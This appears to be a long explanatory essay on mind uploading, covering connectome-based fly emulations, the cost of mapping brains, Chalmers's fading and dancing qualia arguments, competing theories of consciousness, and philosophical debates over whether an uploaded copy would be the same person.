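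Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Because Eon had not published the details, he could not tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

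*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd model built to show the danger. The team connected the worm's connectome to a different virtual fly body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes this body as modelled from microscope images of a real fly. The team sent signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The hybrid walked realistically even though worms have no legs, and all the learning had taken place in the added network.

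The worm-fly hybrid used a different method from Eon's. It was trained by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning. The Transmitter reports that Eon used this too, but Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Peer reviewers of the hybrid asked for a missing control, with a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's connectome. One suggested that the worm's own rhythmic activity might have helped with walking. Still, the experiment shows that realistic movement is very weak evidence that a brain has been copied faithfully. The shuffling test on the 2024 model is better evidence that the fly's wiring matters than anything in Eon's video.

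### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's 70 million. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Asimov Press now thinks that about $100 million and five years could be enough.

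The difference comes mainly from methods that reduce human labour. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge tissue up to twenty times, so light microscopes can show details that once needed an electron microscope. Protein barcodes make each neuron glow in a distinct colour, so broken pieces of the same cell are easier to match. Google has released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons with far fewer errors for people to correct.

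Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at either price. The Wellcome estimate works out at $100 to $300 per neuron, and the newer one at about $1.40. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm mapped. The newer mouse estimate therefore depends on costs falling by a further factor of about seventy.

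Multiplying the mouse estimates by 1,200 would give about $120 billion for a human connectome at the lower price and $9–26 trillion at the higher one. Neither is a useful forecast. Costs per neuron have fallen steeply before and might fall again before anyone attempts a human brain. But imaging costs also depend on tissue volume, and human and mouse brains differ more in volume than in number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that raw images would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 times as much for a human. The multiplied figures also cover only the map. Nobody can estimate the cost of measuring the properties of cells and synapses until someone establishes which properties an emulation needs.

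Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so this would have taken about ten hours. Without a human connectome, the team estimated the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers. The scan was far too coarse to show cells, so the individual connections were guesses. The model also had an average of 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

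### How could anyone test a copy of one individual?

Shiu and colleagues based their model on one fly's brain and tested it on other flies. This worked because the circuits for feeding and grooming are very similar across flies. An upload would also have to reproduce what makes one individual's brain different from others. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the main neurons of the mushroom body, a region flies need for learning about smells, vary a good deal from one fly to another, so a typical fly is a poor guide to the region where a particular fly's memories are likely to be.

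The Carboncopies Foundation argues that testers should compare an emulation's internal activity with that of the living brain, since a simulated body can hide errors. Zanichelli and colleagues would also test whether the model and the brain respond the same way when someone stimulates particular neurons. Even an emulation that passed these tests might be a very good model of an average fly, without anything the original fly had learned.

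A fly version of the blind test for preserved brains would come closer. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then give maps of their brains to modellers who didn't know which was which. The modellers would set any unknown properties of the cells using other flies, because fitting them to the trained fly's behaviour would reveal which smell it avoided. If their emulations reliably avoided the right smell, the information must have come from the maps. As a control, the modellers could scramble the connections in the mushroom body and see whether the memory disappeared. None of the fly models has been tested this way, and success would show only that the emulations had reproduced one simple memory from each fly.

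For a human upload, testers could ask about events that appear in no diary or recording but that a witness could confirm. A language model trained on the person's writings would have to guess. People contradict themselves when questioned twice, so a fair test would allow the upload's answers to differ from the original's as much as the original's own answers differ from one week to the next. If scanning destroyed the brain, testers would need to collect the original's answers beforehand and could not ask the original more questions later.

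## Would an emulated brain be conscious?

If an upload felt nothing, it would hardly matter whether it counted as the same person, because nobody would have survived. The philosopher Huaping Wang poses a dilemma for optimists, arguing that an upload's continued existence is pointless if it isn't conscious, and that if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to the original person. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second needs a separate argument about identity.

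We have no instrument that detects consciousness and no generally accepted theory of it. Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that a system of any material can be conscious if its parts interact in the right way. He sides with the functionalists. He admits that we have no idea how silicon could produce experience, but says we have no idea how neurons do it either, and we know of no difference that would explain why only neurons can. This shows only that the question is open, so he also gives an argument for functionalism.

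### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that two systems with the same functional organisation, in fine enough detail, have exactly the same experiences. He calls this principle organisational invariance. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs, but not what the components are made of. It has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that for a brain, a description at the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough.

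He begins by supposing that the principle is false and that you have a silicon duplicate, called Robot, whose parts interact exactly as your neurons do but which feels nothing. You are at a basketball game, with fans shouting around you, players in bright red and yellow, and a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that accepts the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same outputs. Then the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so they no longer need converters between them. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left. At every stage you say and do exactly what you would have without the surgery, and at the end you are a copy of Robot.

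On this supposition, your experience disappears at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. The surgeon could switch your experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. If a neuron seems too large a step, the surgeon could replace it a few molecules at a time. Chalmers finds a sudden disappearance very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

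Alternatively, your experience might have faded. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the series Joe. Joe might see a tepid pink where you saw bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar and feel only a twinge of headache. But his brain works just as yours did, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He reasons well and pays attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is feeling. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when you fall asleep, but then your behaviour and judgement change too. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that a rational conscious being can judge its own experience roughly correctly. That leaves the third possibility, that your experience stayed the same throughout, in which case Robot is conscious.

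### Switching between neurons and chips

The argument so far leaves open that your duplicate is conscious but sees blue where you see red. The people partway through the replacement might see purple, and they would not be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a second argument for this case, which he calls dancing qualia. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for what experiences are like, such as the look of red.)

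Suppose the surgeon replaces your brain with chips in ten steps, a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Suppose the first step does, and the surgeon instead installs its chips as a backup next to the neurons they duplicate, with a switch between the two. While you look at an apple, the surgeon flips the switch and your experience changes from red to blue. When the surgeon flips it back, your experience changes to red again. Yet you notice nothing, and don't even pause mid-sentence, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way.

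Chalmers originally found this harder to accept than Joe's mistake, but he now thinks the fading argument is the stronger of the two. He concedes that the switch cannot rule out very small differences in experience, or differences that depend on a system's speed or history. The surgeon also could not use one switch for half the brain, because flipping it might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare.

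Together the arguments imply that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation and not on its material. Chalmers accepts that your experiences would continue even if the surgeon replaced each neuron with a tiny person who passes on the right signals, and then replaced all these people with one person who keeps written records of every neuron's state. The whole system would have your experiences, but the person keeping the records would not. Ned Block and John Searle treat cases like these as objections to functionalism. Chalmers replies that it would seem just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience if we did not know that they do.

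Applying Chalmers's principle to uploads assumes that a computer can functionally duplicate a brain. If neurons do something that no computer can reproduce, the principle could still be true, but no upload would meet its condition. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points to work by the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao on the possibility that only neurons and their supporting cells could perform their functions. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that an upload need not be an exact copy, as long as its parts match the brain's to within ordinary background noise. No existing emulation comes close to that. A human emulation with gaps like those in the 2024 fly model would not be a functional duplicate, so the replacement argument would give no reason to think it conscious.

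### A simulated storm is not wet

Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anything wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a mind to have a mind. According to Carboncopies, he made the same point about digestion in 1990, and later writers have used tornadoes, fire and photosynthesis. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) add the example of a simulated kidney, which doesn't filter blood.

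Chalmers replies that some properties do survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on the material, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts affect one another. The rainstorm example therefore counts against conscious uploads only if consciousness depends on the material as wetness does, which is the point in dispute. The computer example does not settle the dispute either, so functionalists need the replacement argument to show that consciousness depends only on how the parts affect one another.

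The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks uploads are unlikely to be conscious, according to IEET, and his favourite example is photosynthesis. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a critic's blog post, summarises his position. Pigliucci agrees that the brain is a physical machine, but he thinks that something as yet unidentified in its biology gives rise to consciousness, and that we cannot expect to reproduce consciousness until we understand that biology well enough to imitate it physically.

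Pigliucci's photosynthesis analogy is a fair warning against reading too much into Chalmers's remark that we know of no relevant difference between neurons and silicon, since we may know too little to see one. But the analogy is weakest on the point most important to his argument, because a chemist can check whether a system photosynthesises by testing for sugar, whatever anyone believes about simulations, and we have no such test for consciousness. If consciousness depends on something in neurons that silicon lacks, Pigliucci also still has to say what Joe experiences as his neurons disappear.

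### Does experience depend on being alive?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls his view biological naturalism. As Bekkers and Ciaunica describe it, he ties consciousness to the precariousness of living things, which must keep their metabolism going or fall apart. For Seth, a brain's most basic task is to keep a body alive by predicting and regulating its internal state, and feelings such as hunger and fear grow out of that regulation. An emulation could reproduce all the calculations involved in controlling a heartbeat, but it would have no life of its own to protect, since its hardware does not begin to decay when the program stops.

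Bekkers and Ciaunica reach a similar conclusion from a more radical premise. They reject physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, and hold that experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. On their view, a conscious subject is like a whirlpool in an ocean, a part of the whole that keeps itself distinct. The physical sign of a subject is autopoiesis, the process by which an organism continually produces the components that produce it, including its own boundary. Since no computer program does this, they call mind uploading "incoherent". They would, however, accept a silicon system that built and maintained itself as a new form of life and a candidate for consciousness.

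Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that an organism must work against decay to remain one. But it doesn't follow that only something doing this work can have experiences, unless one already accepts their account of what a subject is. They support that account mainly by arguing that physicalists cannot explain experience. Even if physicalism fails for that reason, other non-physicalist views remain, including some that allow conscious machines.

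Replacement also raises a difficult question for any theory that ties experience to life, which is whether the body or the neurons must be alive. Someone with chips in place of all their neurons would still have a living body, with a beating heart and a metabolism to maintain. If a living body is enough, this person might be fully conscious, and an upload might need only an artificial body that maintained itself in the same way. If the neurons themselves must be alive, we need to know why those particular cells matter so much. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* finds that philosophers often leave unclear what a close link between consciousness and biology would be.

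### Why the hardware might matter

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a machine could in principle be conscious, but an emulation on an ordinary computer probably would not be. The theory assigns each physical system a quantity called phi (Φ). Roughly, phi measures how much more the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its parts do separately. To find it, you imagine cutting the system in two where the cut would make the least difference, and work out how much of its causal structure would be lost. If some cut would lose nothing, phi is zero and the system as a whole is not conscious.

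A brain region whose neurons are densely connected in both directions should have high phi. An emulation's neurons are numbers in memory that a processor reads and updates a few at a time, so they don't physically act on one another. The processor's physical wiring is the same whether it is running a brain or a spreadsheet. A perfect emulation on such hardware might therefore have almost no consciousness, even if it said it was conscious. Neuromorphic hardware might be different, because its circuits are physically connected somewhat as neurons are and affect one another directly.

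On this theory, the early stages of neuron replacement could be harmless, because phi might stay high if each chip physically replaced a neuron and kept its connections. The danger would come when a conventional computer took over the chips' work, as in versions of gradual uploading where the artificial parts send their processing elsewhere by radio.

Chalmers's switch is a problem for the theory. If your brain were connected to both a neuromorphic circuit and a conventional computer performing the same calculations, the theory implies that switching between them could change your experience a great deal, but you would never notice. Its defenders can accept this result, and so must anyone who thinks that hardware matters independently of what it does. They can't check it by measurement, because a system as large as a brain can be divided in too many ways for anyone to calculate phi exactly.

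### Can you be badly wrong about your own experience?

The fading argument depends on Joe's mistake being implausible, but neurologists see patients who make similar mistakes. People with anosognosia have a disability caused by brain damage but are unaware of it. In one form, Anton syndrome, people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see.

Chalmers considers people who deny their own blindness, and replies that their capacity to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's works as well as yours. He notes that Joe makes no strange inferences and shows no sign of confusion. According to Mogensen, Block argues in reply that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience give him false results. Chalmers calls these processes healthy because they have the same functional organisation as yours, but this assumes that functional organisation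 is all that matters, which is what he is trying to prove.

Block's objection is serious, though none of the medical cases matches Joe's. Patients with anosognosia can be sincerely and completely wrong about having visual experience. But their error comes from damage that changes how the brain works, and other people can expose it by asking them to describe what is in front of them. Joe would be wrong about all his senses, and no examination of his behaviour could reveal it. Anosognosia makes fading experience easier to believe in, but it doesn't show that experience could fade while everything else stayed the same.

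Healthy brains may offer a closer comparison. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that visual experience can arise from local activity at the back of the brain, even when the person can't report it. If he is right, experience and judgement can diverge without any injury. Mogensen also cites evidence that normal experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because there would be no experience during them. This makes consciousness switching on and off a little less bizarre than Chalmers suggests.

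Searle imagines that, as chips replace your neurons, you realise you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly saying that you see a red object. Chalmers has a good reply, which is that your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, so nothing in them corresponds to your new belief that you are going blind. Searle can hardly say that the chips are having the thought, so the belief would have to be unconnected to anything happening in your head.

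### Is there always a fact about what Joe feels?

Mogensen tries to defend the biological view without attributing any error to Joe. Suppose that your experience of the game is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern must occur in neural tissue. The pattern doesn't change as chips replace neurons, but it becomes unclear whether it is still brain activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a dimmer one, so at no stage is he both definitely conscious and badly wrong about his experience.

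Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which we cannot discover. On this view, experience would have to vanish at one particular neuron. Mogensen offers a second comparison to make that seem less absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. Perhaps Joe's experience could likewise weaken physically without the world seeming dimmer to him.

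Mogensen's defence needs two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. The second is holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Mogensen needs holism to handle the case where the surgeon replaces only the neurons that handle vision. Without it, you would presumably lose your visual experience but keep your hearing and your headache, and you would make Joe's mistake by still insisting that you could see. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations, so he cannot easily dismiss this assumption.

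If Mogensen's argument succeeds, biological theorists can escape the fading qualia argument. But he hasn't shown that consciousness requires neural tissue. A drawback of his account is that if someone with a half-replaced brain complained of a headache, there would be no fact about whether they were in pain.

### Why the upload's word would not settle it

An accurate upload of you would say that it was conscious, probably with conviction, because its builders would have copied the processes that lead you to say so. A true functional duplicate would make this claim whether or not it felt anything, so hearing the claim should not change how likely you think it is that the upload is conscious.

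This also limits what an experiment could show. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) says that whether an exact functional copy would have experiences is an empirical question, which we could answer by building one and seeing what happens. But we would only see that it behaves like the original. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has argued for a similar reason that we should remain agnostic about conscious computers. Chalmers says there is no point in performing his switch experiment, since we already know that the subject would report no change. He still thinks the report would be hard to dispute, which is a mistake if his opponents expect the same report.

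Susan Schneider, another philosopher, has proposed a chip test in which doctors temporarily suppress part of your brain, let a chip take over, and ask you to check whether you still have the relevant experience. Eric Schwitzgebel and David Udell object that the people the test is meant to persuade already doubt that silicon can support consciousness, so they have no reason to trust the introspective report of someone who now depends partly on silicon. Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument against Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024).

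The chip test would be useful if it failed. If you said the colours had gone dull, the chip would clearly not be doing the neurons' job, and doctors could stop before replacing anything else.

We believe other people when they tell us what they feel, though we can't check that directly either. But other people resemble us in their biology, their origins and how their brains work, so we don't have to decide which resemblance matters. We would have to decide for an upload, because it wouldn't resemble us in all these ways.

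Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying about losing consciousness once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who seem perfectly normal. That is a plausible prediction about what people will believe, but they would be just as reassured if their friends were losing consciousness, because with a perfect replacement their friends' behavior would stay the same. Nicholas Agar bases his wager against uploading on the fact that this risk can never be ruled out completely.

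## If a copy can exist beside the original, can the copy be you?

If uploads are conscious, one built from a scan of your brain would remember your childhood, share your plans and believe that it was you. Pessimists argue that it would be mistaken, because the same scan could have left you alive. You would then exist beside the upload, with no reason to think that you had become it. They conclude that if the upload is someone else when you survive the scan, it is also someone else when the scan kills you.

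### One copy or a thousand

The philosopher Bernard Williams made what is called the reduplication argument against any theory that says a later person is you because they have your memories and character. Any process that gives your memories to one later person could give them to two. They cannot both be you, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is you. But then it is hard to see how either would have been you if the other had never existed, since that person would have had the same memories and got them in the same way.

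Walker (2011) applies the argument to computers in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, although he is an optimist. He imagines technicians scanning his brain and loading the record into a thousand robots, which all wake at the same moment and claim to be Mark Walker. Only computing power limits the number of copies.

The best-known version is Derek Parfit's, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller on Earth often uses a teletransporter to get to Mars, because a spaceship would take several weeks. When he presses a button, a scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there builds an identical body out of new matter. About an hour after he pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars with his memories.

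In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a traveller uses a new scanner that records him without destroying him, as the scanners on his earlier trips did. But it damages his heart, so he will die within days, while his replica on Mars is healthy. Most people in his position would feel that they were about to die and that somebody very like them would live on. Yet the machines made this replica in the same way as all the earlier ones, so if this one is not the traveller, perhaps the original traveller died on his first trip.

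Teletransportation rebuilds a person's physical structure, whereas uploading reproduces only how the brain's parts work together. Chalmers thinks the two raise closely related questions about identity once we grant that uploads can be conscious.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives the argument for uploading in a short form. Technicians upload Dave without harming him, so there are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. DigiDave may have rights of his own, but not these. The obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. The argument then runs:

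1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist has to reject one of them. The second premise is attractive because whether DigiDave is Dave ought to depend on the two of them and how they are connected, not on whether a brain in another room is still alive.

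The logic of identity supports the first premise. Consider three claims:

- Dave is BioDave.
- Dave is DigiDave.
- BioDave is not DigiDave.

Suppose Dave is uploaded and his biological original survives, so that BioDave, the original, exists beside DigiDave, the upload. If BioDave is Dave, and Dave is DigiDave, then BioDave is DigiDave, because identity is transitive. But BioDave could go swimming while DigiDave stayed on his computer, so they seem to be two people. Anyone who says that Dave is DigiDave must therefore deny that Dave is BioDave, deny that there are two people, or change the rules of identity.

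Copies can be different people even before their lives diverge. If Walker's thousand robots woke in identical rooms, nothing in their minds would distinguish them for a moment, but there would still be a thousand of them. Demarest, in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, goes further and argues that conflicting properties are neither necessary nor sufficient to make two descendants distinct. A time traveller who met her younger self, for example, could be standing and sitting at the same time and still be one person. On Demarest's view, the descendants are distinct simply because the original branched, though she admits that why branching should have this effect remains a deep puzzle.

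Some people accept the first premise because they imagine the scan from the inside: you lie down, the machine scans you, and you get up in the same body. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, objects that this description assumes the answer by using "you" only for the person who gets up. The upload also remembers lying down. Technicians could put a virtual reality headset on the original during the scan and show the upload an unchanged room. The upload would then seem to have stayed put and the original to have moved.

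Wiley is right that you can't tell from continuous experience which of the two you are, but facts about identity don't have to be detectable from the inside. If someone secretly swapped your coin for an identical one, you couldn't tell, but it would still be a different coin. So someone who thinks you are a living body can accept everything Wiley says about headsets.

### Accepting that the scan kills

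On a biological view, the conclusion is correct and unsurprising. BioDave is Dave because his body has gone on living, and DigiDave is a new being with Dave's memories. On this view, you survive a scan only if your body does, however many uploads follow. The 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites also asked about teletransportation with new matter. Among supporters of a biological view, 70 per cent called it death and 12 per cent survival, compared with 22 per cent and 67 per cent among supporters of a psychological view.

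Walker tries to show that this view is hard to accept. In one of his stories, aliens warn you that tonight a stroke will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Walker reports that most people he has asked would choose the replica. He stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live with the stroke than die. If you still choose the replica, he argues, you must expect to survive as it.

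In another story, scientists discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night to protect us from radiation. On a biological view, you would have existed only since last night. Walker thinks most of us would conclude instead that we had existed for years, and would go on looking after our children and using our driving licences.

These stories are weaker evidence than they seem. People might keep their jobs and families after such a discovery because nothing else would be workable, whatever they believed about identity. The stroke story depends on an informal sample, and most of the students and friends whom Walker asked about Parfit's teletransporter would not step into it. Their intuitions about replicas therefore conflict.

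Walker also appeals to the law. If courts adopted a biological view, a murderer who didn't share it could kill a rival, step into a replicator and emerge as a new person, legally innocent of the crime. Walker takes this as a reason to reject the view if the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced. But legislators could make replicas answerable for their originals' crimes without believing that the replicas had committed them, just as a company that buys another can take on its debts. The example is therefore a good argument about what the law should do, but only weak evidence about who the replica is.

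### Adding a rule against branching

Psychological theorists often reply that a later person is you if that person is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, explains why reductionists need this non-branching clause. Reductionists hold that a person's survival consists in more basic facts, such as continuity of memory or of brain tissue. Those facts can usually link one earlier person to several later ones. Without the clause, reductionists would have to accept either that identity is not transitive or that there are several people in one body.

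The clause blocks the inference that if DigiDave is not Dave after a harmless scan, he is not Dave after a destructive one either. A destructive scan destroys Dave's brain, so DigiDave has no rival and can be Dave.

If an upload is you only when there is no other, your survival depends on what happens to someone else. Suppose a scanner destroys your brain and technicians in London start an upload. On this view, you have survived. But if a technician in Tokyo starts a second upload from the same file at the same moment, neither upload is you. The technician in Tokyo has then ended your life, even though the London upload is the same as it would have been otherwise.

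A nondestructive scan makes the result even odder. BioDave and DigiDave are both continuous with Dave, so a strict reading of the clause implies that neither is Dave. The man who gets up from the scanner would have begun to exist only minutes earlier, even though the scanner only recorded his brain. It is also unclear how to word the clause. Gustafsson argues that earlier attempts are inadequate. A good version would have to settle whether a copy counts as a rival while it is only a file on a disk.

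Walker argues that people who rule out branching are really relying on the biological view. He says that if technicians destroy the original and make three replicas, either none of them is the original, as a biological theorist would say, or one is, and only something like a lottery could decide which. But he is too quick to equate the two views, because a biological theorist thinks that even a single upload is not you, while someone who only rules out branching thinks that it is.

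Dependence on outside events may also be a weaker objection than it seems, because most theories face a similar problem with ordinary brains. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain, and the patient survives. In the case Chalmers treats as the standard example of fission, each half goes on working in a separate body. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original. If the person with the left half is not the original when the right half lives, then by the reasoning about DigiDave, that person is also not the original when a surgeon destroys the right half. Real patients would then die in the operation, which is very hard to believe.

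This is a good reason to doubt the second premise, even for people who think they are their brains. Someone who thinks you are a whole organism can avoid the problem, because the patient's body stays alive with the remaining half of the brain.

### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory also blocks the argument, but it favours the original when the original survives. Roughly, a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. After a nondestructive scan, BioDave is Dave because he has Dave's body as well as his memories. After a destructive scan, DigiDave is the closest continuer, so he is Dave. The theory fits what many people want to say about both cases.

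Chalmers notes that some will still find it unacceptable for your survival to depend on something outside you. Imagine DigiDave wakes after a supposedly destructive scan and hears a rumour that doctors have saved the original brain. According to the theory, he should hope the rumour is false, because if it is true he is not Dave. Ties are another difficulty. If technicians destroy Dave's brain and start a thousand identical uploads, none is closer to him than the rest, so the theory implies that Dave has not survived as any of them.

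The theory also needs a rule for cases where the copy and the original overlap. Suppose DigiDave starts on Monday and BioDave dies on Friday. If we choose the closest continuer on Monday and that choice is final, Dave dies with BioDave. If we choose again on Saturday, only DigiDave is left, so he becomes Dave. But he was someone else all week, and that person has disappeared without any change to DigiDave's mind or hardware.

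Making the choice final is less strange, but it makes Dave's survival depend heavily on timing. He survives if his brain dies just before the upload starts, but not if it dies a second later.

### Two people before the scan

David Lewis found a way to allow branching and keep the ordinary rules of identity. He thought of a person as extended in time and made up of stages. Two people can share all their stages until Monday and separate when technicians make a copy, just as two train routes can share a track out of a station and separate at a junction. Philosophers call this multiple occupancy. On Lewis's account, BioDave and DigiDave were never the same person, so their separation doesn't violate transitivity. Before the scan, people who used the name "Dave" were unknowingly talking about both of them.

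The drawback of this view is how it counts people. If technicians upload a copy of Dave on Monday afternoon and leave him alive, two people ate his breakfast that morning. With a thousand uploads, the number would be a thousand and one. Lewis softens this by allowing us to count people who share a stage as one for everyday purposes. But the strict number still depends on what happens after breakfast, and nobody at the table could know it.

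Someone about to be scanned might think, "I hope I wake up in the computer." On Lewis's view, two people share that thought, and only one of them will get what he hopes for. Neither can tell beforehand which one he is, because they are in the same position until the scan.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, objects to using stages to defend uploading. Philosophers who divide things into stages usually allow any stages to make up an object, even Napoleon's stages and those of the International Space Station, but it doesn't follow that Napoleon became a space station. Lewis can answer that only stages with the right psychological links make up a person. But pessimists deny that a scan provides the right link, so Lewis's account shows that an optimist can describe copying consistently, but not that a copied person survives.

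Stage theory, a related view, holds that each of us is a single momentary stage. "Dave will be uploaded" is true if a later stage has the right link to the present one, and several later stages can have that link. The theory doesn't require anyone to share a body with a thousand others, but it implies that, strictly speaking, you are not identical to anyone who existed this morning.

### One person on two branches

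Defenders of branching identity say that Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave, so neither is merely a copy. One defender, Michael Cerullo, says an active successor must have at least half of the original's psychological structure. He relies partly on epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut most of the connections between the halves of the brain. He thinks each patient's consciousness split in two and continued on both sides, though that interpretation is controversial. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that scan-and-copy uploading preserves identity as well as gradual replacement does. In an article for IEET, they add that a nondestructive scan splits a person into descendants with equally good claims to being the original.

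If both descendants are identical to Dave in the ordinary sense, they are also identical to each other, which is the original contradiction. Wiley avoids it by making personal identity a one-way relation from a later person to an earlier one. BioDave was Dave, and DigiDave was Dave, but it does not follow that BioDave is DigiDave, just as two cousins can descend from one grandmother without being the same person. Wiley accepts that this is not identity in the strict mathematical sense, and he blames much of the confusion on using the word "identity" for both.

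He looks only backwards because memories are always of the past, and because there is one past but no single settled future. He therefore considers "Who will I become?" essentially a nonsense question. But anyone deciding whether to have a scan is asking about the future. In *asymmetric personal identity*, Ted Sider shows that looking backwards and looking forwards can give different answers. In his example, Mitty at night can properly regret what Mitty did by day, which suggests they are the same person. But Mitty by day lacks the usual reason to care what will happen to Mitty at night, which suggests they are not.

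Wiley's own advice also depends on what people can expect to happen to them. He says that people who would hate for any later person to feel that the upload had failed should choose destructive scanning, "confident of their survival". A one-way relation removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why someone about to lose their brain should expect to wake up.

Identity could instead be relative to a time, so that BioDave and DigiDave were one person on Sunday and are two on Tuesday. Schwarz's *Bader against contingent and occasional identity* summarises an objection by Ralf Bader, which uses a case where two things split at once and a part of each joins with a part of the other. For an uploading version, suppose that technicians scan Ann and Bea without harming them, then merge the two records into one upload, Cleo. If an upload used to be whoever it split off from, then before the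 scans Cleo was Ann and Cleo was also Bea. But Ann was not Bea, so identity would not be transitive even at a single time. Defenders could say that nobody survives a merger, but they would have to explain why people can survive splitting and not merging.

### Is a person like a play?

Walker thinks that the argument from copies mixes up two kinds of identity. He borrows a distinction from Charles Peirce between tokens and types. A page might contain twenty instances, or tokens, of the word "the", but they all belong to a single word, or type. Shakespeare's handwritten *Hamlet* was a token and is now lost, but the play is a type and survives in every faithful copy. Walker suggests that a biological view is right about tokens of people and a psychological view is right about types. If technicians destroy his brain and run copies of his mind on a thousand robots, the original token is gone,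 but the Mark Walker type has a thousand new ones.

This explains why people's intuitions about replicas conflict. Saving three weeks in a spaceship isn't worth losing a token, but escaping a severe stroke may be. It also explains why the traveller left on Earth has a better claim to be Parfit than the replica does. He is the same token and the same type, while the replica is only the same type. Walker thinks someone facing a destructive scan should expect a real loss and ask whether benefits such as immortality and greater intelligence make up for it.

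It is unclear, though, what a person's type includes. Every experience changes a mind, whereas a play's words mostly stay the same. If your type is your exact psychological pattern, you will have a different one by this evening and, as Wiley accepts, two copies will belong to different types almost as soon as they wake. If your type is broad enough to last a lifetime, other people might fit it too.

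The molecule-for-molecule twin that Chalmers imagines would fit Walker's account, but its survival would not be yours. If Walker wants an upload's survival to mean more to you than the twin's, he needs to add a condition about how the upload got your memories.

### Faxes, novels and paintings

Goldwater argues that scan-and-copy uploading could preserve a person only if persons are abstract objects. He compares uploading to faxing. The original sheet of paper stays where it is, and the fax machine sends instructions that another machine follows to mark a different sheet. Goldwater says uploading works the same way, so a person could be uploaded only if the person is the information and not the thing that stores it.

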